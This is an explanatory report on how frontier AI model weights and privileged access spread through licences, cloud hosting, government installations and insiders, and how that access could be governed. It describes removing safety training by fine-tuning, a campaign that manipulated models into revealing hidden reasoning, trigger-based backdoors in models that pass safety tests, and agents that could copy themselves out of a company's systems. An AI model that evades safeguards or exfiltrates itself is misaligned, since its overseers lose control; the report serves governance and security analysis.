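# Early and exclusive access to frontier AI model weights: how it spreads, what it risks and how it could be governed

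## What access to model weights is and why it differs from using a model

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their developers let a few partners, employees and government bodies use a new model before the public does. Some of these early users also get deeper access than the public ever will, or work under fewer restrictions. Most send queries to a model that its developer still controls, but a smaller number hold the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Reporters tend to call both "access", although a developer can cut off someone who sends queries and can do very little about someone who has the file.

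### Weights and what it takes to run them

A language model generates text through a long series of arithmetic operations. Software first splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a group of numbers. The model multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers to produce a score for every token that could come next. The software uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

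Training adjusts the weights in small steps over an enormous amount of text until the scores become good predictions. Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. After that the weights stay fixed, and whatever the model learned, including its tendency to refuse, is somewhere in them. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

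Running a model is harder than storing its weights, because the weights have to sit in the memory of specialised chips, and a large model needs many of them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so well-resourced actors are the main worry at the frontier. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights.

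Customers of an AI service use more than the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model from the system around it, which adds a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. Refusals usually come from the weights, but filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, so they are not included when the weights are transferred.

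### What the developer keeps under hosted access

With hosted access, a customer's query travels to a data centre, the model runs there, and only the output comes back. Other companies' software sends queries through an application programming interface (API). Because every query passes through machines that the developer or its cloud host runs, the developer can monitor use, limit how fast customers send queries, investigate abuse, change the safeguards, close an account or retire the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists these controls.

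In July 2026, OpenAI used these powers against a group of users who were extracting its models' hidden reasoning. The models produce this reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI hides it partly because others could train a model on it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how the group manipulated the models into reproducing it. The activity began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI closed one of the pathways, added a check that holds back output that might expose reasoning, and worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that came in through them. It had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core of the activity to people at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer,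 but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that it offered no hard evidence. All of this was hosted use, and nobody obtained weights. Stopping it still took OpenAI close to four weeks, and the company gave no success rate for the attempts, so hosted control is far from perfect.

A provider's power to update a model matters at least as much as its power to cut off access. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), OpenAI was also bringing part of the improvement to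 GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using. Those customers did not have to install anything and could not decline the change.

### What it loses with a readable copy

Weight access is the ability to read, copy, run or change a model's weights. Once a recipient has a readable copy and the hardware to run it, its queries no longer pass through the developer's machines. The developer gets no logs, so it cannot detect or trace abuse, and it cannot end the recipient's access by closing an account. The recipient can also run the model without the developer's filters. If the developer finds a flaw, it can offer a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that the fix works only where the people running the model choose to adopt it.

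Tse and colleagues write about weights that anyone can download. A developer that gives weights to a single company under contract, as some do, is better placed because it knows who has the file, can demand deletion and can sue. But its control is now legal rather than technical. Toh and Jain describe the loss of control as applying to each copy, and on that reading the loss is the same whether the copy is held by a single licensee or one of a million downloaders.

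A developer also cannot reliably recall a copy of the weights. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so even an inspector who watches a recipient delete the weights from one machine cannot tell whether copies remain on others. If the file leaks, there are soon too many copies to count. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of scientists, as saying that nobody can roll back all existing copies once the public can download them. A developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but opening it is irreversible. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) adds that one bad decision of this kind can therefore pose a threat indefinitely, which is a reason to judge a model by what it may enable in later years as well as on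 the day of transfer.

Organisations can have ordinary reasons to want the weights themselves. A hospital or ministry may need to keep its data on its own premises, some sites have no reliable internet connection, and some safety research requires looking inside the model. Not every transfer creates a readable copy, because a developer can encrypt the weights it places with someone else.

### Training the safeguards out

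Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and anyone able to train the model can remove it with a little more training. This is probably because refusal training leaves the model's underlying abilities in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that later training rarely alters what a model can do and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" on top.

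In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had published, for under $200 of computing, as Toh and Jain recount. That model is now very old, and the price is a poor guide to what the same work would cost on a frontier model, but the general result has held up. Tse and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in November 2026, conclude that a small number of examples can still undo safety training, that a few steps of further training often defeat current methods for making a model refuse or forget, and that tests of these defences can overstate how robust they are. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

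The risk of someone removing a model's safeguards depends on who holds the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, and places the concern with highly motivated malicious actors. The risk is therefore lower when the recipient is a known company with a contract, but if the weights leak, one skilled team can remove the safeguards and pass the result to people who could never have done the work. Retraining can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues report that benign datasets can erode a model's refusals, so a licensed recipient may cause this simply by adapting a model to its own documents.

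Keeping hazardous material out of the training data from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues do, seems to be the most durable defence at present. Further training cannot easily teach a model what it never learned, and Tse and colleagues find that models built this way resist tampering far better without performing worse on unrelated tasks. The models can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies with the query. Filtering can also conflict with the purpose of privileged access, since a recipient who wants a model to find software flaws, for example, needs the knowledge that a cautious developer would filter out.

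### Three levels between a query and the file

There is a range of partial access between sending a model queries and holding the file that contains its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this range into three levels for outside evaluators, who test whether a model could do serious harm. Each level also covers how much information the developer shares and how much time the evaluator gets.

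| Level | What the user can do with the model | Information and time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, query-only ("black-box") | Send queries and read outputs; use versions from different points in training, or a version without refusal training; read the raw reasoning; switch filters on and off | Basic facts on training data and set-up, more on safeguards; at least 20 business days |
| AL2, partial internals ("grey-box") | All of AL1; see the probability the model gives each output token; change how the software picks tokens; see the filters' verdicts; train the model further on the user's own data | Adds tool settings and detailed evaluation methods; at least 20 business days |
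| AL3, full internals ("white-box") | All of AL2; see and change the intermediate results of the calculation; train towards a goal of the user's own design; test the filters directly | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports; more than 20 business days |

AL1 already goes well beyond what the public gets. An evaluator may query an unreleased model with its refusals and filters off, but still sees none of the weights. In practice, access falls short of the scheme, at least in the time allowed. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that query-only access is still typical of most third-party evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

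AL3 access is not the same as possessing the weights. Hurel and colleagues place reading and rewriting the weights at this level, but Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use many of the same tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this "de facto white-box" access, meaning that the user can run any process on the model but cannot copy it. If a user trains away the model's refusals, this happens on the developer's machines, where the developer can notice and delete the result. The protection is imperfect because internal signals can reveal a model's design and, in some research, have allowed people to reconstruct parts of the weights.

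### Distillation

Ordinary queries can also be used to copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or internal signals of another. Suppose a company with an ordinary account sends 100,000 programming problems to a frontier model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then takes a smaller model whose weights it holds, the student, and adjusts those weights so that the teacher's answer to each problem becomes more probable. After enough examples, the student solves new problems more as the teacher would. The teacher's weights never left the developer's servers and none were copied into the student, but the student now shows some of the same behaviour. The student may not have had the teacher's refusal training and has none of its filters, so, as OpenAI warns, it can gain the ability without the safeguards.

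A student model distilled from a teacher acquires only part of what the teacher's weights contain. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites work in which students performed well but still differed substantially from their teachers. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students picked up behaviour relevant to standard tests even from number sequences generated by the teacher. Students trained on the teacher's text hardly acquired its hidden habit of refusing whenever a trigger appeared, but those trained on the teacher's scores for each possible token acquired much more of it. Seeing those scores requires grey-box access, so the level of access affects how much a recipient can distil.

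Hidden reasoning may also help, though the evidence is mixed. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive security work, one with the exact reasoning and one with the summaries users normally see. The copy trained on exact reasoning generally did better at first. OKdiario reports that after further training, it did better only at the largest computing budget tested and did worse at smaller ones. OpenAI has a commercial interest in protecting the exact reasoning, and its conclusion from the study seems firmer than these results support.

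Distillation is a standard technique. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six Chinese companies, including Z.AI, of abusing it, but still describes it as legitimate and useful.

### Four ways for access to be privileged

Kembery and colleagues break access down into which part of a model a developer shares, what people may do with it, and who gets access. With timing and safeguards added, someone's access can be better than the public's by being earlier, exclusive, deeper, or subject to fewer safeguards. Having one of these advantages doesn't imply having any of the others. They can also be temporary. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened it more widely and through an API, and finally published the weights,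 which left the partners with only their head start.

Three invented cases show how the four can occur separately. A bank queries a model three months before release to look for flaws in its own software, and the developer has loosened the model's refusals for security work. A cloud company stores the encrypted weights of a model that the public already uses, but does not have the key. A researcher downloads the weights of a year-old hosted model under a licence open to approved applicants.

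| Invented case | Earlier | Exclusive | Deeper | Fewer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes, by three months | Yes, until release | No, queries only | Yes, looser refusals |
| Cloud company | No | Yes, nobody else stores the file | No, it cannot read the file | No |
| Researcher | No | Partly, approved applicants only | Yes, can read, run and change the weights | Yes in effect, the hosted filters stay behind |

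The bank has the most privileges, but the developer could quickly revoke all of them. The cloud company has the encrypted file and can do almost nothing with it until it runs the model. The weights must then be decrypted in its data centre, and the developer relies on confidential computing, which uses hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. The researcher works with an older model that the public knows well, but is the only one of the three with a readable copy of the weights. The licence can forbid sharing them and a court can punish a breach, but neither can recover copies that have already been shared.

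## Companies and laboratories that receive weights by contract

Developers of closed models put their weights on other organisations' machines, usually under one of three kinds of contract. A licence lets another company use a model in its own products and sometimes change it. A hosting contract has a cloud company run the model, either for the developer or for the cloud company's own customers. An isolated installation puts a copy inside a site with no connection to the internet. (Developers of open models also deliver weights early to some companies, as DeepSeek has done with chipmakers, but the public soon gets the same file.) The parties usually announce how long a deal lasts and who else may sell the model. They rarely announce who can read the weights, which matters most for security, so outsiders have to infer it or rely on unnamed sources.

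### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft probably has the broadest publicly known licence to a frontier developer's technology. It has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and owned about 27% of it after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. Under the older terms, OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. After such a declaration, Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The contract also barred Microsoft from building AGI on its own with OpenAI's research.

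The two companies replaced these terms in October 2025. According to OpenAI's summary (2025), an independent panel must now verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft can pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The summary also sorts OpenAI's intellectual property into categories and mentions weights explicitly.

| OpenAI's property | Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
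| Models and products, including models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Through 2032 |
| Weights, model architecture, the code that runs a model and the code that trains it further | Microsoft keeps its rights; the summary gives no separate end date |
| Research: confidential development methods, and models meant only for internal use or research | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
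| Consumer hardware | None |

The line between research and everything else is unclear, as Lockwood also observes in notes on the agreement. The most natural reading is that a model counts as research while OpenAI keeps it for internal use, and that the longer-lasting rights cover the weights of models it sells. If so, Microsoft has a claim, at least until 2030 or AGI, to some models that the public may never see. OpenAI does not say in its summary how often Microsoft uses that claim, or how soon after training it may do so.

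In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI can now serve all its products from any cloud, though they still ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, whereas under the October terms they were to run until the panel verified AGI.

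The April announcement does not mention weights, research rights or the panel. An amendment normally leaves other clauses in force, so the October categories probably still apply, but neither announcement reproduces the contract. The loss of exclusivity matters most for the spread of weights, because an exclusive licence restricts the developer as well as its rivals. Most reports, such as The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, concentrate on OpenAI's new freedom to sell through Amazon and Google, but a non-exclusive licence should also leave OpenAI free to license the same technology to a second company. The October terms with Microsoft even cover publication, allowing OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet "requisite capability criteria", which the summary does not define.

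A company can have the right to use weights without having a readable copy of them. Microsoft certainly has OpenAI's weights in its data centres, because it runs OpenAI's models on Azure. It very likely has readable copies too, since rights to the weights and to the code for further training would be of little use without them. Neither company confirmed this in its announcement, or disclosed how many Microsoft employees can reach the weights, how Microsoft must protect them, or whether it must delete them when the licence ends.

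The terms are a little clearer about what Microsoft may build. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before AGI has been declared, the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI described those limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they would not have constrained a typical frontier model in 2025. The clause implies that Microsoft may use OpenAI's technology to develop its own models, though it's unclear whether that includes distillation.

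Microsoft has since begun to release its own models, called MAI. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described this as a move from "consuming a frontier model to fully participating at the frontier". The article concludes that OpenAI effectively helped to train its biggest rival. That may be true of Microsoft's experience and staff, but the public terms are not evidence that any MAI model contains something learned from OpenAI's weights.

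### Apple's reported access to Gemini

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would power a new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and other features, but they gave no financial or technical details. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects press reports on the deal. Bloomberg reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year and use a model with 1.2 trillion weights. The Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud-computing contract, not a licence.

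Two months later, The Information's *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model* (2026) described much deeper access. The Information had already reported that Apple could fine-tune a version of Gemini, which means training it a little further so that it answers the way Apple wants. The new article reported that Apple "has complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities" and can use this access to produce smaller models. It attributed the claim about smaller models to one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. Other outlets repeated the story widely but added no evidence. Gruber (2026) and 9to5Mac, for instance, both quote the same passage.

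The passage may mean Apple's data centres or Google's. Apple is the subject of the sentence, so "its own" most naturally refers to Apple, and The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* takes it that way. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) paraphrases the sentence with Google as the subject, and in that version the data centres could just as well be Google's. The Financial Times' account of a cloud contract fits Google's data centres better, as do reports from early March that Apple had asked Google to look into dedicated servers for the new Siri. Both readings could be right if Google's servers answer users while Apple keeps a copy for development.

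If Apple runs Gemini on its own machines, the weights of a leading model have left Google's facilities, and Apple may have a copy it can read. If Gemini runs on Google's machines, Apple has an unusually broad form of hosted access, which Google could still cut off. "Complete access" could describe either arrangement, since a developer can give outsiders full use of a model's internals without letting them copy the weights.

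Apple's right to distil Gemini also leaves open whether it has the weights. According to MacRumors, Apple trains its smaller models on Gemini's answers and a summary of its reasoning, both of which it could get through queries. With the weights, Apple could also train on the scores Gemini gives each possible token. The Decoder describes the resulting models as giving the same answers as Gemini and reaching them in the same way, which is too strong a claim for distilled models.

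Apple has reason to want smaller models. Gemini reportedly has 1.2 trillion weights, far too many to fit in a phone's memory. A student model that fits on the device can answer faster and without an internet connection.

The Decoder remarks that Apple is paying for what Chinese companies allegedly do in secret. The training method is much the same in both cases, but Apple has Google's consent, which lets Google set conditions, such as which tasks Apple may distil or what safeguards the student models must have. If there are such conditions, neither company has announced them. They would matter a good deal, because a student model that runs on a phone has its weights stored there. Some of Gemini's capabilities would then be in files on devices that Apple has sold, and those files would remain after the contract ended, even if Gemini's own weights never left a guarded building.

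### Cloud companies that host other developers' models

Hosting contracts put frontier weights on far more outside machines than licences do, mainly because, among developers of closed models, only the largest technology companies own enough data centres. Developers commonly rent chips from a cloud company to run their own service, or let the cloud company sell the model to its customers. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

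OpenAI depended mostly on Microsoft at first but now uses several hosts. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to run its services on Google's cloud as well. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium AI chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft said jointly that their October 2025 terms had not changed. Two months after the AWS deal, the two companies changed those terms to let OpenAI offer its products on any cloud.

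Whether a host can read the weights depends on how the machines work as well as on the contract. A host can store encrypted weights it cannot read, but they must be decrypted before the model can run. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the lowest layers of software can then inspect the memory that holds them. In a rented data centre, the host has that control unless the developer uses confidential computing or has sole use of the machines under a special arrangement.

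So a host without such protection could read the weights, although its contract presumably forbids this. A cloud company also has a strong commercial reason to comply, since customers would leave if it copied one of their models. This protects less against a single employee who breaks the rules or an attacker who has taken over the host's systems. The announcements by Microsoft and OpenAI cover which products may run on which cloud, who pays whom and until when, but not whether a host's staff can read the weights or whether any technical barrier would stop them.

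The two hosting arrangements also differ in who monitors users. When OpenAI rents machines and runs its own service, the queries reach OpenAI. When a cloud company sells the model, customers have accounts with that company, which may keep the records and close accounts. For this reason, OpenAI needed outside providers' help during the distillation campaign of July 2026. Using several hosts therefore divides control over how the model is used between the developer and the hosts, even if every copy of the weights stays secure.

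A hosted model can look like a private copy to the organisation that uses it. Sandia National Laboratories is one of the three main American nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Sandia's *SandiaAI chat*, it set up its own instance of ChatGPT in its own Azure cloud "box", rather than simply buying a corporate licence, so that employees could ask sensitive but unclassified questions. The separation is meant to protect Sandia's data and does not mean that Sandia received the weights. Since the instance runs on Microsoft's cloud, it is best counted as hosted access.

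Several developers now run their models in the data centres of direct competitors. Google hosts OpenAI while selling Gemini. Microsoft hosts OpenAI while selling its own MAI models and, unusually, also has a licence to the models it hosts. A third case may be Anthropic, hosted by SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. AI Tool Briefing's *OpenAI Files for IPO* claims that a SpaceX prospectus shows Anthropic paying $1.25 billion a month for computing power. This is a second-hand account on a minor blog, so it needs checking. If it is right, Anthropic's weights are almost certainly on SpaceX's machines in some form, but it doesn't show who can read them there.

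### An OpenAI model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has the best-documented isolated copy of a closed frontier model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Scientists at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) both report that Microsoft would take part in the deployment, but neither explains its role. Microsoft's rights may have made its involvement necessary, since the two companies did not agree until October 2025 that OpenAI could offer its API to American national security customers on any cloud.

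Joshua Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026 and described the delivery of the weights in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that April. He writes that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's newest reasoning models. Keating does not attribute this detail to anyone by name, and the laboratory's August 2025 announcement does not cover how the weights arrived. But he interviewed the people who run the supercomputer, so the account is fairly credible. Vox Media has a commercial agreement with OpenAI, which the article discloses.

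Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed the installation on 28 August 2025, when it announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network. The laboratory says the machine moved to that network "earlier this year", while Vox says it moved in August. If Vox is right, the weights spent about three months on a less secure network, where scientists used the model for a wide range of research. The move could also have come before the weights were delivered, given the laboratory's wording. The laboratory had planned the move from the start and announced it with the original agreement.

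Locked cases and guards protect the weights only in transit. After delivery, the main known protection is isolation. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so a thief could not simply download the weights from outside and would need an insider's help or some other way to reach the system. Public accounts do not establish whether the file on Venado is encrypted, who holds any key, whether OpenAI may inspect the machine, or what happened to the briefcases.

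Most scientists who use the model at Los Alamos never handle its weights directly. They type questions at their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT, and Venado sends back answers. This is hosted access, with a government laboratory as the host instead of OpenAI. Presumably only the few people who administer Venado could reach the weights. Demand was nonetheless large, and Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

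The permitted uses are broad. The laboratory lists research on how plutonium ages and on guardrails against biological threats, and researchers there also hope that the system can help maintain the nuclear arsenal. For the work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers who hold security clearances. OpenAI did not explain whether its reviewers can block a use or only advise against it. They cannot monitor queries remotely, as they could with an ordinary customer, so what they know about the model's use on Venado depends on what the laboratory shows them. The agreement as published does not specify whether the laboratory may train the model further on its own classified data.

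By contrast, OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon limits deployment to the cloud and leaves the company in charge of the safeguards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*.

Los Alamos got deeper access to o3 than the public, but not earlier access, because OpenAI had released the model to ordinary users in April 2025, the month before the delivery. An isolated copy also becomes outdated unless someone brings a new one. OpenAI's later account, *Advancing the next era of national science*, mentions "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming them, so Los Alamos may have received a successor to o3. According to Vox, moving Venado to the classified network cut off some scientific projects that had been using it, which is one reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research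 and one for less sensitive work.

### The arrangements side by side

The table separates what a recipient is known to have from what it probably has.

| Recipient | Depth of access | Timing | Exclusivity | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, as licensee of OpenAI | Rights to weights and to the code for further training; probably a readable copy (AL3) | OpenAI's products ship first on Azure; no published head start for Microsoft's own staff | Exclusive until April 2026, non-exclusive since | Good on rights, from OpenAI and Microsoft; none on who can read the file |
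| Apple, using Google's Gemini | "Complete access" with the right to fine-tune and distil; weight access if the data centres are Apple's | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: one report in The Information that relies on an unnamed person |
| Google and Amazon, as hosts of OpenAI | Weights on the host's machines wherever these run OpenAI's models; whether the host can read them is unknown | Unknown | AWS is the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier | Good that the deals exist, from Directions on Microsoft; none on who can read the weights |
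| SpaceX, as host of Anthropic | Probably weights on its machines; whether it can read them is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak: a blog's account of a prospectus |
| Sandia, through Azure | Hosted access to a separate instance, apparently query-only (AL1) | No sign of early access | None beyond having its own instance | Good, from Sandia National Laboratories |
| Los Alamos, with Sandia and Livermore as users | Weights of o3 on a government machine; users send queries, and whether administrators can read the file is unknown | About a month after public release | Three laboratories share the copy; no sign that others are barred from a similar deal | Good on the installation, from Los Alamos National Laboratory; fair on the delivery, from Vox alone |

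## Employees and models used only inside the developer

A developer's own staff use a model before any outside recipient does, and some keep using versions that outsiders never see. Most staff query the models through internal tools, which is a form of hosted access, and a smaller group can read the weights. Developers rarely publish the size of either group.

### What different insiders could take or do

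An employee who can read the weights can copy them, and the main practical obstacle is their size. Two terabytes of weights take much longer to move out unnoticed than a document, and a developer can slow the theft further by limiting how fast data leaves its network. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how developers protect their internal models, notes that Anthropic described such limits in a February 2026 risk report.

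Someone who can change a model's weights could do harm without stealing them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) cites research from 2024 in which models passed every safety test but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. If a saboteur planted such a trigger in a model that helps train other models, the fault could pass to them.

An employee who can only query an unreleased model has no weights file to steal. They could save its answers, tell a competitor what it can do, or share their account. They could also try to distil it, though the number of queries this takes would show up in the developer's logs. Misuse of the model may be the larger worry, because internal versions often lack the public version's safeguards. Developers commonly keep "helpful-only" models, which have no refusal training, for research and safety tests. An employee with access to one could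 get help that the public model would refuse.

Access to use a model can also leak. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government body, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. They do not mention any leak of weights. In April 2026 a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also as a hosted model.

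Many employees also know how their company builds its models. Someone who steals training code, chip designs or research results without the weights still has to train a model. But this material is useful to a competitor, takes up little storage space and is spread across ordinary documents and messages. Nearly all the court cases about departing employees involve this kind of material.

Software agents now have internal access too. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one platform. An agent's access depends on its permissions. One that edits a product's code may be unable to reach the weights, while one that manages training runs might be able to read or move them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model with enough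 access could try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

### How far internal models are ahead

Outsiders usually learn about the gap between internal and public models when a developer announces a result. In the summer of 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, but Delaney and Acharya wrote later that month that the mathematics model would stay internal for months.

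On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from the same model. Many of the manuscripts included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians outside the company could read the papers but could not question the model or inspect its weights.

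These two cases are too different to show whether the gap, measured in months, is growing, but they suggest that early access has become more valuable. In 2025 OpenAI's staff had a model that did very well on contest problems with known answers. In 2026 they had one that produced possible research results, and OpenAI chose which problems the model worked on and when anyone else saw the output.

Developers need time to test and improve a model before releasing it. They also have a commercial reason to hold it back, which becomes stronger as models get better at research. A company whose model speeds up its own work may not want to sell the same help to its rivals. Delaney and Acharya give the example of Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and offered only to its engineers. They add that a thief who wants to reach the frontier, and not just follow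 it closely, has to steal an internal model before its release.

In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, internal models also include versions of public models that have fewer safeguards, greater abilities or access to the company's training systems. Researchers train some of these to deceive or to be as dangerous as possible, in order to study the behaviour or find out what an attacker could achieve. These versions may be more dangerous than the developer's newest model, even if they score no higher on ordinary tests.

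### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented theft by an employee of a frontier developer, and it did not involve weights. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about those data centres. The indictment's seven categories of trade secret cover Google's chips, the machines built around them, the software that coordinates them and a networking component.

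Ding began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a month of his first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either. The indictment cites more than 1,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors put the number at more than 500 at trial.

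Google already logged file transfers and limited the most sensitive documents to staff who needed them. It noticed Ding uploading more files on 2 December 2023, and an investigator questioned him within six days. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention his earlier uploads. Google found those only at the end of the month, about 19 months after the first one, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. His signed statement gave Google little protection, which is a warning for anyone relying on a recipient's promise to delete a model's weights.

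In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official as saying that he stole the secrets "on behalf of China's government". On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, and Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

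The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge considered it too low for what Ding had done. Even so, a sentence of under a year seems a weak deterrent for someone who could sell a frontier model's weights. A court might punish that more severely, but Ding's case does not show how a court would value the weights. The case is also weak evidence on whether an employee could remove a model unnoticed, because terabytes of weights cannot be pasted into a notes application.

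### Suits over departing employees

Lawsuits between AI companies have mostly concerned code and designs. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok models, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to the San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI alleges that Li sold shares in the company for roughly $7 million and, on the day the last of the money became available, copied confidential documents from his work laptop to a personal system. xAI also alleges that he renamed and compressed files, deleted logs and later admitted the theft in a handwritten document. None of the reported allegations concerns weights.

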